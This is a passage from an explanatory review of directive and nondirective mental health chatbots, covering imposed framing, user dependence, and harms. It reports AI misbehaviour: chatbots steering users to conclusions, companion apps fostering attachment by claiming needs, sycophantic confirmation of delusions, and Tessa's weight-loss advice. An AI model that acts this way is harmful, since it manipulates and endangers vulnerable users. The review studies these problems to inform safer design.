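These habits are worse in combination. Suppose the student who failed her exam tells such a chatbot that she is too stupid for her course. It replies that she passed her other exams, so she can't be stupid, right? She types "maybe". The chatbot says that's great and asks her to write down the new, more balanced thought. The transcript shows a completed exercise in which the student tested a belief and changed her mind, but the chatbot chose the evidence and drew the conclusion, and she merely didn't argue. If asked about the other exams,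 she might have said that she passed them by copying a friend's notes.

Each step of a structured method builds on the one before, so an early misreading can also mean that the evidence and the replacement thought are both about a belief the user never held. When one user felt stressed about not having done enough work, CRBot assumed that they were dissatisfied with their progress. A reviewer pointed out that the stress could instead have come from the unfinished work itself, which would involve different thoughts and need different strategies.

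Users sometimes resisted CRBot's suggestions. One had forgotten a friend's birthday and, when CRBot suggested explaining this to the friend, replied that it would be rude. That fits the prediction that people can recognize and reject open advice. The leading questions are more worrying because they don't look like advice. On average, CRBot wrote about 248 words per conversation and the user wrote 94, so users had fairly little room to make their own case.

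Wang and colleagues did not test whether users adopted the chatbot's account or merely went along with it. A user who types the expected answer to finish the exercise may soon return to her own view.

### Bad CBT or too much direction?

A CBT therapist could accept all these criticisms and still defend the directive style. Good CBT depends on collaborative empiricism, in which therapist and client investigate a thought together without knowing in advance what they will find. On this view, a chatbot that supplies the counter-evidence itself is doing CBT badly. The scales that experts use to rate CBT include collaboration and guided discovery, so such a chatbot should lose points on them. Padesky made much the same complaint about human therapists in 1993.

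This is a good defence of CBT as a therapy but a weaker one of CBT chatbots, because guided discovery is one of the skills that Herbener and colleagues' chatbot lacked. If a style is safe only when used skilfully, and chatbots tend to lack the skill, designers have a practical reason to avoid the style until chatbots improve. Human therapists also sometimes state the conclusion instead of letting the client reach it, as Aaron Beck did at the end of his model dialogue with the student.

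Training might close the gap. In *TherapyGym*, Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026) had a small language model practise CBT on simulated patients. Another model scored each ten-turn session on skills from the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, and the training reinforced behaviour that scored well. CBT practitioners then rated sessions from before and after training. The average skill score rose from 0.15 to 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1. A score of 0.57 is about 3.4 on the original 0-to-6 scale, where 3 is satisfactory. Collaboration rose from 0.15 to 0.55, and feedback, which includes checking how the client has taken what the therapist said, rose from 0.16 to 0.60. These two skills should help a chatbot notice when it has framed the problem wrongly.

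But the researchers left guided discovery out of the training score because experts couldn't agree on how to rate it. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Guided discovery scored 0.23, the lowest of the 11 skills, compared with 0.57 for collaboration. Baldo and colleagues had a similar problem. Their psychologists agreed fairly well on which turns were inquiries (0.71), less well on interpretations (0.45) and least on challenges (0.34).

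Low agreement between raters matters because the skill-based defence of CBT depends on telling a question that helps someone discover something from one that leads them to the therapist's answer. If trained raters reading the same transcript often disagree about which kind a question is, developers can't easily train a model to ask the first kind, and a company can't easily show that its chatbot does so. Simulated patients add another difficulty because a simulation may accept a reframing that a real person would only pretend to accept.

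### Holding back interpretation until the user has spoken

Some developers try to prevent imposed framing by controlling when a chatbot may interpret. In *PSY-STEP* (2026), a prompt for the first stage of a counselling dialogue tells the counsellor to listen reflectively and ask gentle, open questions, and not to advise or reframe. The stage has fewer than 15 turns, and the counsellor must complete a planned series of actions in order, without skipping any. The counsellor is therefore low in content directiveness during this stage but quite high in process directiveness.

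*PsyProbe* (2026) describes a more flexible system for exploratory counselling. It keeps a running record of the user's psychological state and asks follow-up questions to fill gaps in it. This could have helped CRBot with the user who was stressed about work, because "stressed" leaves out what the stress is about. However, the record also includes signs of thinking errors, so the system is already assessing what is wrong while it appears only to ask questions.

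A third approach lets the chatbot choose its strategy turn by turn. *Steering the Compass* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces 9,688 synthetic CBT sessions in which each counsellor reply is labelled with one of eight strategies, such as listening, guidance or cognitive reframing. A model first chooses a strategy based on the conversation so far, then writes a reply to fit it. In principle, this would let a chatbot go back to listening when a user says "maybe". But the synthetic clients came from a collection of negative statements already paired with thinking errors, so the training sessions include no clients who are simply right about their situation.

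All three methods give the user more chance to speak before the chatbot interprets the problem, which should make the interpretation better informed, but it still isn't the user's own. A chatbot that waits 14 turns before telling the user they are catastrophising still imposes a framing, unless it asks whether that seems right and can drop the idea if the user disagrees.

### How a reflective chatbot can impose a framing

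A chatbot can change a user's account without advising or interpreting. When one CRBot user wrote of feeling embarrassed, the chatbot summed this up as "tough". A reviewer objected that embarrassment is just embarrassment, and that the new word led the user to think of the experience as hard. Padesky gives the example of a therapist who makes the same mistake by calling a "tough" week "challenging". CRBot is directive, but it made this mistake while reflecting, and a purely reflective chatbot could do the same in every message.

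The emotion labels that Notsu and colleagues counted are a larger version of the same problem. Nearly a third of replies named an emotion that the user hadn't. If a user says her sister forgot her birthday and the chatbot replies that she must feel abandoned, it has guessed how she feels and presented the guess as sympathy, even though it gave no advice. The guess may help, since naming a feeling can make it less intense and some people struggle to find the words. It does harm only if it is wrong and the user adopts it. Notsu and colleagues suggest that asking the user how she feels reduces this risk, because she can then find a label and test it herself.

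A chatbot's account can also become more fixed as a user keeps returning to the same event. *Reading Too Much Into It?* (Fong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave eight language models 604 short stories about ambiguous social encounters. Each model first listed possible explanations. The researchers then asked three more times without adding any facts, and the last time they asked for a clearer answer. In some versions of the stories, the narrator mentioned symptoms of depression or social anxiety.

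To track how the models described the narrator, the researchers scored each reply as follows:

score = (1/*N*) × Σ(*v* × *c*)

Here *N* is the number of interpretations about the narrator, *v* is 1 for a favourable interpretation, 0 for a neutral one and −1 for an unfavourable one, and *c* is the interpretation's certainty, which is 1/3 for "possible", 2/3 for "likely" and 1 for "certain". A reply with two favourable interpretations, one "possible" and one "certain", would score (1/3 + 1) / 2, or 67%.

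| What the narrator mentioned | Negative explanations of the event, first reply | Score, first reply | Score, fourth reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No symptoms | 30.5% | 3.8% | 17.7% |
| Depression | 38.9% | 4.9% | 20.0% |
| Social anxiety | 33.6% | 5.2% | 23.4% |

By the fourth reply, the models' answers were more favourable to the narrator and more certain, although the models had received no new information about the event. Part of the increase came from the last question, which asked for a clearer answer. But when the researchers asked that question without the earlier conversation, the replies were less certain and less favourable, so the repeated asking also contributed.

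The results for depression raise a different concern, because mentioning low mood made the models' explanations of the same event more negative. People with depression already tend to read ambiguous events negatively. A depressed user who asks why a friend didn't wave may therefore get an answer that reinforces her bias, along with reassurance that it wasn't her fault. She could feel supported but also more convinced that the friend dislikes her.

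This experiment is only indirect evidence about chatbots that reflect, because its models were answering direct questions. The stories were synthetic, a language model did the scoring, and Fong and colleagues did not measure effects on users. Notsu and colleagues cite research in which affirming replies made users more certain that they were right in a conflict and less willing to repair it. In those cases, though, the chatbot strengthened the user's own account instead of replacing it.

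Truax's findings about Rogers suggest that chatbots might also steer users by choosing what to reflect. The transcript studies can't show whether they do, because the researchers counted what chatbots added to users' accounts but not what they left out.

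## Dependence on the chatbot under each style

A transcript of one session can't show whether the user will still need the chatbot for advice or comfort a month later. Researchers have studied reliance on comfort far more than reliance on advice, mostly with general chatbots such as ChatGPT.

### How researchers measure dependence

The simplest way to measure dependence is to ask people about it. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used five statements that people rate from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). One is "I think I am emotionally dependent on the chatbot," and another is about being unable to bear losing access to it. A separate scale for problematic use covers failed attempts to cut down, lost sleep, and lying to family about how much they use the chatbot. A newer scale, described in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI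 Affective Bonding* (2026), also covers guilt about neglecting the AI.

Few people agree with the dependence scale's strongly worded statements. The average score in Fang and colleagues' study was only 1.45 after a week of daily use, so the scale may detect serious problems in a few people but miss mild reliance in many. The problematic-use scale has a different flaw. One of its statements is about turning to the chatbot to relieve helplessness or anxiety, which is what mental health chatbots are for. Someone who opens Wysa for a breathing exercise when she panics would have to agree, although she is using the app as intended.

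Researchers can also measure time of use, which doesn't depend on people answering honestly but is hard to interpret. The average Therabot user spent six hours with the program, which looks like good engagement in a treatment trial, but a critic of companion apps could read it as reliance. Both could be right about different users, since one person may spend an hour practising a skill and another may spend it asking for the same reassurance ten times.

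A third kind of evidence is contact with other people. Fang and colleagues asked how many relatives and friends participants had seen or heard from in the past week, and how many they could talk to about private matters. Using a chatbot could raise or lower these numbers. Huang and colleagues found Reddit users who used a chatbot to rehearse difficult conversations, which might lead to more contact, and others who used one in place of friends or a therapist.

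Researchers can also look at what happens when access ends. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes an experiment that randomly assigned people to AI adjusted to seek or avoid a relationship. At the end, 44% chose to say goodbye to the AI, and they reported more distress at the separation than those who did not. On average, relationship-seeking AI did not produce significantly more goodbyes, because people also said goodbye unusually often to the most relationship-avoiding versions. A goodbye may sometimes just be polite, so it is a weaker sign of dependence than distress.

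### The MIT and OpenAI trial

Fang and colleagues, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, ran the most detailed experiment on these outcomes. They asked American adults to talk to ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They analysed data from the 981 people, out of 2,539 enrolled, who followed the instructions and completed the surveys. These participants were not selected for depression or anxiety, and about seven in ten had never used a companion chatbot.

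The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three kinds of conversation and one of three ways of talking to ChatGPT: typing, speaking to an "engaging" version of its voice mode, or speaking to a "neutral" version. They prompted the engaging voice to express its feelings openly and reflect the user's emotions, and the neutral voice to stay formal and give clear, informative answers. In Heron's terms, the engaging voice was mostly supporting and the neutral one mostly informing, so comparing the two voices is the closest the trial comes to comparing styles.

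Each day, people in the personal group got a personal topic to discuss with ChatGPT, such as what they were most grateful for. The non-personal group got tasks like planning a film plot or a dinner party, though a few tasks were to ask for everyday advice, such as whether to confront a noisy neighbour. The open-ended group chose their own topics. The study did not control whether ChatGPT responded with advice or questions.

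The table shows how much each group's dependence differed from that of the text group or the open-ended group, in points on the five-point scale. Both analyses adjust for time of use.

| Group | Minutes a day | Dependence at the end | Dependence, weekly analysis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text | 4.35 | Comparison group | Comparison group |
| Neutral voice | 5.56 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Engaging voice | 6.16 | −0.11 | −0.05 |
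| Open-ended topics | 6.02 | Comparison group | Comparison group |
| Non-personal topics | 4.92 | +0.02 | −0.01 |
| Personal topics | 5.12 | −0.06 | −0.02 |

In the analysis of final scores, Fang and colleagues report significantly lower dependence with both voices and with personal topics, but none of the differences in the weekly analysis is significant. An error in the first analysis may be one reason for the discrepancy. Its table lists 981 observations, but the degrees of freedom fit 4,905, or five per person. If the researchers counted everyone five times, their margins of error are less than half the correct size.

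A further analysis in the same paper also adjusts for people's background and personality, and its margins of error are about twice as large. In this analysis, only users of the engaging voice are still significantly less dependent than text users. The difference is about 0.13 points, or less than a fifth of a standard deviation. A press account excerpted in MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* reports more bluntly that voice mode made no difference.

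Adjusting for time of use also leaves out any dependence the engaging voice may have caused by getting people to talk for longer. People given that voice talked to ChatGPT the longest, and longer use went with more dependence. The researchers first measured dependence after a week of use, so the starting level includes any effect from that week.

Dependence was about 0.04 points lower with the voice that reflected emotions than with the voice that gave information, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is weak evidence against the idea that a warm, reflective chatbot quickly makes ordinary users dependent. It provides little evidence about people in distress, who have more reason to come back for comfort.

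### What heavy use does and doesn't show

The trial's best-known finding is that people who used ChatGPT more did worse. For each standard deviation of extra daily use, dependence at the end of the trial was about 0.11 points higher. Heavier users were also slightly lonelier, spent less time with other people and had more problematic use, after adjusting for their earlier scores. This pattern is strong enough to hold despite the likely counting error.

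But the researchers did not assign people to heavy or light use. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week would have had more to talk about and fewer people to see, and might have scored higher on every scale even if ChatGPT had no effect. Alternatively, heavy use may have replaced time with friends. The trial can't separate these explanations, and since everyone used a chatbot, it also can't show whether using one at all affects loneliness. On average, loneliness and contact with people both fell slightly during the month, possibly because of the time of year.

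Among heavy users, those with non-personal topics were more dependent than those with open-ended ones, which seems to support the worry about advice. Fang and colleagues describe a "technology-dependent" pattern, in which people who use a chatbot heavily for advice, explanations and decisions are highly dependent on it but share little emotion. They suggest these users may come to rely on the chatbot for thinking and lose confidence in their own decisions.

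This finding would be important if it held up, but the reported *p* of .006 for the difference between topics would rise to about .2 if each person were counted only once. The pattern also combines separate correlations, and Fang and colleagues warn that no single user necessarily has all its features. Most of the non-personal tasks, such as explaining inflation to a child, have little to do with advice about one's own life.

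Average scores may also hide the users most at risk. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 3 million conversations and surveyed over 4,000 users, alongside the same trial. They found that a small number of users produced a disproportionate share of the emotional content.

### How common heightened attachment is

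OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of users in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The company defines this as signs of an exclusive attachment at the expense of real relationships, well-being or obligations. The technology newsletter Platformer calculated that this was about 1.2 million people, since ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time.

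The true number could be quite different, because rare problems are hard to count. If 1,000 of a million users are too attached, a detector that finds 900 of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest would flag about 1,900 people, more than half of them by mistake. OpenAI acknowledges some false positives and expects its estimates to change as its methods improve. The estimates could also miss people whose messages never reveal how much they depend on ChatGPT.

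The 0.15% is a share of all ChatGPT users, including those who use it only for code or recipes. Surveys suggest that about a quarter of users have turned to AI for emotional support. If all the attached users came from that quarter, the weekly rate among them would be about 0.6%. The rate could be higher among people who use a chatbot mainly for their mental health, but OpenAI's figures don't include a separate rate for them.

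OpenAI also trained a newer model to respond better to signs of attachment. In its example, a user says they prefer talking to AI. The model replies that it is there to add to what people give the user, not to replace them, and then asks what makes talking to it feel easier. The reply combines both styles because it steers the user towards other people but ends with an open question. OpenAI estimates that replies falling short of its guidelines became about 80% less common. This estimate measures only ChatGPT's replies, and it is not yet known whether users became less attached as a result.

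### Whom people would rather talk to

Another approach is to ask people whom they would turn to next time. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which people recalled a significant emotional experience and chose whether to discuss it with an AI or a stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other, regardless of their choice, for a five-minute text chat. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other, and 944 people remained in the combined analysis.

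People rated the AI above the human listener mainly if they had already wanted an AI. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI over a stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. Shi and colleagues call this path dependence, meaning that using one source of support makes people more likely to choose it again.

Going by the group sizes in the paper, however, about 68% of those assigned to the AI had wanted an AI from the start, as had 62% of those assigned to a stranger. Preference for AI rose by only about 2 points after a chat with an AI, but fell by about 17 points after a chat with a stranger. Most of the gap between the two groups arose because people who had talked to a stranger became more willing to do it again. This is encouraging for anyone trying to direct users back to human company, but it is much weaker evidence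 that a short chat with an AI draws people away from it.

The evidence for a shift towards AI is stronger in the paper's last study, which uses the same 981 people as the MIT and OpenAI trial. Before and after the 28 days, the participants said whom they would choose for venting or talking about personal issues. They could choose both an AI and a human, so the figures add up to more than 100%.

| Daily conversations | Would choose an AI | Would choose a human |
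| --- | --- | --- |
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

In the personal group, preference for AI rose by 11.6 percentage points and preference for humans fell by 10.3. The non-personal group's preferences hardly changed. After adjustment for starting preferences, the personal group's odds of choosing an AI were about three times those of the non-personal group, and its odds of choosing a human were roughly half.

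Before the trial began, 31.6% of the personal group and 20.2% of the non-personal group were willing to choose an AI, a larger gap than random assignment usually produces. Being told to discuss personal matters with ChatGPT every day may have made people who disliked doing so more likely to drop out. If so, the people left in the personal group were unusually open to AI, and the shift might be smaller among users in general.

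People can also come to prefer a chatbot without depending on it. Someone who had nobody to talk to at night, and now has a chatbot, has gained an option. The personal group's preference moved furthest towards AI, but its dependence scores were no higher than those of the other groups and possibly a little lower. People may turn to a chatbot first long before they would feel distressed without it, or they may never feel that distress.

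Shi and colleagues also found that, of ChatGPT's behaviours, validating the user's feelings most strongly predicted a later preference for AI (odds ratio 1.98 for each standard deviation), followed by expressing affection (1.80) and empathy (1.79). Inquiring into personal information was the only one of 13 behaviours, by ChatGPT or the user, that did not predict a change in preference. These results do not clearly separate the effect of comforting users from that of asking them questions, because a separate measure of personal questions did predict a preference for AI. So did offering support resources, which is closer to a directive style. People who bring more problems to a chatbot will get more of all these responses, so the results may mostly reflect what users wanted to talk about.

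*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a policy paper by much of the same team, argues that people seldom set out to get emotional support from AI. For example, a worker might ask for help with a tense email, complain about the colleague it is for, and get a sympathetic reply. The paper's main evidence for a lasting shift comes from the same 981 people, so it isn't independent confirmation. The paper proposes that chatbots tell users when a conversation has turned from a task to emotional support, and that regulators look at changes over months as well as at single conversations.

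If this account is right, people who use a chatbot for advice can come to rely on it for comfort. The worker first asked for help with a task, and might never have opened an app that gave no advice.

### Training for support without dependency

Some researchers have tried to build the goal of avoiding dependence into the chatbot itself. Manir and Oates (2026), in *Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents*, describe a system that writes several replies to each message and sends the best one. It works roughly like this:

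1. The system reads the conversation along with notes on the user's goals, boundaries and vulnerability.
2. A small language model writes five candidate replies. For one of them, the system makes the model's word choices more cautious if the user seems vulnerable.
3. Four other models score each candidate from 1 to 5 on autonomy support, dependency risk, coercion risk and supportiveness.
4. The system combines the scores and picks the reply with the highest total.

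The total, which Manir and Oates call utility, is:

*U* = autonomy − dependency − 1.25 × coercion + 0.35 × supportiveness

Suppose one reply tells a student exactly what to email her tutor and scores 3 for autonomy, 3 for dependency, 2 for coercion and 4 for supportiveness. Its utility is 3 − 3 − 2.5 + 1.4 = −1.1. Another reply asks what she has considered so far and scores 4, 2, 1 and 3, so its utility is 4 − 2 − 1.25 + 1.05 = 1.8. The system would send the second reply, even though it is less supportive. Manir and Oates chose the weights by hand, and under those weights, reducing dependency by one point raises utility as much as increasing supportiveness by nearly three points.

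On 200 test conversations, average utility rose from 0.16 for an ordinary fine-tuned model to 0.41 for the full system.

| Score (1–5) | Ordinary model | Full system | Contribution to the gain in utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomy | 3.79 | 3.81 | 0.02 |
| Dependency | 2.33 | 2.30 | 0.03 |
| Coercion | 2.05 | 1.89 | 0.20 |
| Supportiveness | 3.62 | 3.62 | 0.00 |

About four fifths of the system's gain came from less coercive replies. Dependency risk fell by less than 0.03 points on a five-point scale, a change users probably wouldn't notice.

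Even the gain in utility may be partly an artefact, since the models that chose the replies also graded them. The only human evaluator compared 24 pairs of replies and preferred the full system's in 14. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven more than half the time. All 2,000 conversations in the dataset were synthetic, so there were no users who could have become dependent.

The project also can't test whether a nondirective style reduces dependence, because its training conversations are partly based on that assumption. One of the six types, "autonomy building", consists of supportive, nondirective guidance that encourages people to decide for themselves. The approach might still be useful if researchers trained the scoring models on real users' outcomes, such as whether they kept asking for the same reassurance.

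### Reliance on advice and reliance on comfort

None of these studies randomly assigned people to a directive or a nondirective chatbot and measured their dependence on it, though such a trial may exist. The closest evidence compares chatbots that differ in warmth or relationship-seeking behavior.

The worry that comfort makes users dependent has more support. People who talked to ChatGPT about personal matters became more willing to do so again. In Wang's experiment in Guangzhou, people whom a chatbot had reassured felt they needed it more than people who had practised coping, but the reassuring chatbot also told users to come back, which may have contributed to the difference. Companion apps go further than asking users to return. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users describe companions that often claimed to have needs of their own, which made the users feel responsible for looking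 after them. When one user's parents disapproved of her going to a concert, her companion told her that they might not understand how much it meant to her.

A chatbot like this is comforting but not nondirective, because Rogers's therapist doesn't ask the client for loyalty and a method of levels practitioner wouldn't interpret the parents' motives. The evidence therefore counts most clearly against affection and invitations to return, which designers could leave out of either style. It is less clear whether plain reflection and open questions also make people reliant on the chatbot.

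Hardly any good evidence exists on how much users rely on a chatbot's advice, partly because the questionnaires don't measure it. A student who checks every decision with a chatbot, but feels no affection for it and wouldn't feel empty without it, could score low on Fang and colleagues' dependence scale. In their trial, higher trust in the chatbot was associated with higher dependence. This fits the idea that users treat the chatbot as an authority, but people may also come to trust a chatbot because they already depend on it.

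Beck would hope that users learn the skills and then leave, but trials of directive chatbots haven't shown this either. Most of the students given Kai were still using it after 12 weeks, though that alone doesn't show how many of them could have stopped.

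## Harm under each style

Dependence takes weeks or months to develop, but a chatbot can also do harm in a single conversation. It can give bad advice, give no advice to someone who needs it, or agree with a false belief. Researchers know much more about how chatbots produce such replies than about how those replies affect people.

Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, sorted 119 papers on the subject. The 32 conceptual papers together name 22 types of harm, from privacy problems (13 papers) and false information (12) to an oversupply of chatbots (one). They conclude that the rates of these harms and their effects on users are mostly unclear. Of 29 empirical papers on using chatbots for mental health support, 18 tested chatbots on invented cases and only two analysed conversations with patients. They excluded papers about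 benefits, so the review can't show whether chatbots do more harm than good.

Alexandre Hudon, of the Université de Montréal, points out that reports linking chatbots to psychosis, self-harm and suicide come largely from journalists rather than verified clinical data. The panel in the National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health* thought chatbots were probably harming people but that nobody could measure how much.

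Some of the harms the review describes are more relevant to one style than the other, although it doesn't compare directive and nondirective chatbots. False information matters most when a chatbot gives advice, while sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user, matters most when a chatbot reflects and validates what the user says.

### Tessa's weight-loss advice

The clearest case of harmful advice involves Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders. It delivered a shortened online CBT course in eight conversations of about ten minutes each. According to *Using Chatbot Technology to Improve Brazilian Adolescents' Body Image and Mental Health*, the programme reduced concerns about weight and shape among at-risk American women.

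In 2023, the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) was closing its helpline after more than 20 years and promoting a chatbot, Tessa. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice, raising fears about AI* (2023) reports that Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, asked Tessa how it supported people like her. Its suggestions included healthy eating habits. When she asked for more detail, it gave her weight-loss tips much like those she had heard at Weight Watchers when she was 10. NEDA withdrew Tessa on 30 May, less than a day after Maxwell sent the organization screenshots of the conversation.

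Those tips don't seem to have been in the script. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist who helped lead the team that built Tessa, said every reply in her version was written in advance. But in 2022 Cass, the company that ran Tessa, added a generative AI question-and-answer feature. Fitzsimmons-Craft read Maxwell's exchange and thought Tessa was giving AI-generated replies, according to WMAR 2 News' *chatbot intended to help people with eating disorders turns harmful*. Cass's founder said NEDA's contract covered the change. NEDA's chief executive said that nobody had told the charity about it and that she would not have approved it.

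Tessa also drew an earlier complaint for telling the head of another eating disorder charity, in October 2022, to choose healthy snacks, such as fruit, over a bag of chips. Cass's founder says this line came from the script, but Fitzsimmons-Craft denies that her team wrote it. If the founder is right, a scripted chatbot can also give advice that is wrong for its users. The advantage of a script is that someone can find and delete the sentence, as happened quickly in this case.

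Advice about fruit that would be unremarkable in a general health app was risky for this chatbot's likely readers. The programme was for women at risk of an eating disorder. Its designers excluded from their study anyone whose screening suggested she already had one, and referred those women to other services, including NEDA's helpline. NEDA then closed the helpline while promoting the chatbot to people who were already struggling.

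Nobody seems to have counted how many users received such advice or followed it. The two women who complained worked in the field and recognised the problem at once, but someone who was ill might not have.

Tessa's original script had also gone wrong, but by giving misplaced praise. In *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*, Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2022) reviewed 52,129 comments from 2,409 users. Tessa asked users when they had felt best about their bodies, and one replied that it was when she was underweight. Tessa called it awesome that she could recognise a moment of confidence and offered to help her feel that good more often. Another user wrote that she hated her appearance and had no friends, and Tessa told her to keep recognising her great qualities.

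Chan and colleagues describe the second reply as a standard prewritten one. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* instead takes it as a sign that Tessa was never truly rule-based, since the chatbot included an AI algorithm for adjusting its responses. But Chan and colleagues used that algorithm, which detects whether a comment is positive or negative, to help fix the problem. They also replaced most of the praise with neutral remarks. After many such changes, they checked another 26,305 lines of comments and found only minor errors.

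Tessa's praise was supportive in Heron's terms, so some of this directive programme's harm came from a nondirective response. A chatbot that offered only encouragement could have made the same mistake.

### MYLO's missing advice

MYLO only asks questions, so it is unlikely to recommend a diet. In *A Rule-Based Conversational Agent for Mental Health and Well-Being in Young People*, Wrightson-Hester, Anderson and colleagues (2025) gave it to 24 people aged 16 to 24 in Western Australia for four weeks. All had experienced anxiety or depression, but the researchers again excluded the people most at risk.

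Only eight people completed a survey afterwards, in which they rated 25 possible adverse events from 0 (not at all) to 4 (very much). Their average rating was 0.81, and the highest-rated item was that taking part had not helped with their problems (2.38).

The researchers attributed no adverse events to MYLO, but one participant wrote that it "made the problems worse" because it couldn't give advice or practical help, or hold a proper conversation. This participant had tried MYLO in place of their usual support during periods of mild anxiety, dissociation or depression. They then needed other support, both for the original problem and to make up for what MYLO had lacked, and someone without that support might have fared worse.

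Whether this person's frustration was an adverse event depends on the definition, and it is unclear how much of it came from the nondirective style. Users rated 37 of their 90 conversations with MYLO as unhelpful and 14 as helpful, and they complained of repetitive and generic questions. Better questions might have left this person less frustrated, even without any advice.

Eight survey responses are also too few to show that MYLO is safe. Even if three in ten users had a serious adverse event, there would be about a 6% chance that none of eight users did.

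Wrightson-Hester and colleagues argue that withholding advice protects users from misinformation and from a chatbot that echoes their views. They add that, according to the theory behind the method of levels, advice can worsen distress by helping a person pursue one of two conflicting goals. For example, someone torn between leaving a job and supporting a family might feel worse after reading tips on how to resign.

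That may be true of some problems, but participants' scores for resolving such conflicts did not improve over the four weeks. Some requests, such as the one for time-management strategies, also involve no obvious conflict. The researchers suggest requiring every user to see a notice that MYLO gives no advice before starting a conversation. This would prevent some disappointment but wouldn't help a user who needs information.

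### When reflection becomes agreement

A delusion is a belief that doesn't change even when evidence contradicts it. Agreeing with one goes against the training materials for professionals who work with psychosis, according to *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026). In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) call the recommended approach "non-collusive empathy". The helper acknowledges what the experience is like for the person without agreeing with the belief, and steers them towards coping, safety and professional support.

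A therapist can usually mirror a client's words safely because the therapist also has a separate view of the situation. If a client says that her flatmates are plotting against her, the therapist might reflect back that she feels frightened at home, while noticing that she has hardly slept and that she suspected her colleagues last month. If she then talks about confronting the flatmates, the therapist can stop reflecting and act on those observations.

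A language model has fewer restraints. It bases each reply on the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies, and its training may have rewarded agreement. If it asks the open question "How long have they been plotting?", it gives no advice but treats the plot as fact. It then bases its next reply on a conversation in which both sides have treated the plot as real. Aquilina and colleagues call this build-up "narrative debt" and offer it as a hypothesis.

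One study tested how models respond to delusions, using 40 reported cases to create 30 fictional users. Some believed that an AI was sentient or that they had received a spiritual revelation, and others were emotionally dependent on an AI. A language model played each user in 16-turn conversations that began casually and ended with the user mentioning self-harm, suicidal thoughts or an intention to harm someone. In matched conversations, the same user was equally distressed but had no delusion.

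GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the delusion, at least in part, in fewer than 5% of replies. Llama-3.3-70B did so in 41%, and three smaller open models did so in 53% to 61%. All six models stayed below 6% when the user had no delusion. A reflective chatbot built on a small open model therefore carries a much larger risk of confirming a user's delusion.

*DelusionEval* (2026) compares newer models with original transcripts of conversations that involved delusions. The table shows how often replies contained each behaviour, in percentages.

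| Source of replies | Affirmed the user | Summarised what the user said | Claimed grand significance | Dismissed counterevidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original transcripts | 97.9 | 75.2 | 81.8 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o | 88.6 | 21.7 | 45.1 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.7 | 30.0 | 6.7 | 0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 73.8 | 27.1 | 22.3 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.8 | 20.5 | 33.3 | 4.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 76.6 | 33.6 | 49.1 | 6.9 |

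GPT-5.4 summarised users' words more often than GPT-4o did, but attributed grand significance to them about a seventh as often. Grok 4.20 did both often. A chatbot can therefore reflect what a user says without exaggerating its importance. The rates in the original transcripts are probably high partly because researchers studied conversations that had already gone badly.

Hopeless beliefs pose a similar problem. A chatbot reflects a feeling when it replies "It feels as if nothing will ever get better", but it endorses a prediction when it replies "After all that, it makes sense that you see no future". Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, included hopelessness in a wider test. They simulated users with depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment who each wanted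 something that could worsen their condition, such as agreement with a harmful belief or encouragement to depend on the chatbot. The researchers ran 810 conversations with nine models from 2024 and 2025, and used another model to score the replies from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

Scores were worst for psychosis and mania, intermediate for depression and insecure attachment, and best for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Scores also worsened as conversations went on, though more slowly for depression than for psychosis or mania. The chatbots scored worse on self-harm when depressed users romanticised their suffering. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best average score (1.02), followed by GPT-5 (3.02), and Grok 4 had the worst. Newer models were generally safer than older ones from the same company, except Grok.

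The simulated users were trying to make the chatbots fail, as the University of Oxford emphasises in its account of the study, so these scores don't show how often ordinary users get such replies. The study suggests that catching a bad reply early helps. When the researchers replaced the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation with a safer one, the chatbot's next five replies scored about 0.4 points better. They also warn that making a chatbot more empathetic to prevent one harm could encourage emotional dependence.

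### Whether Rogers's acceptance means agreement

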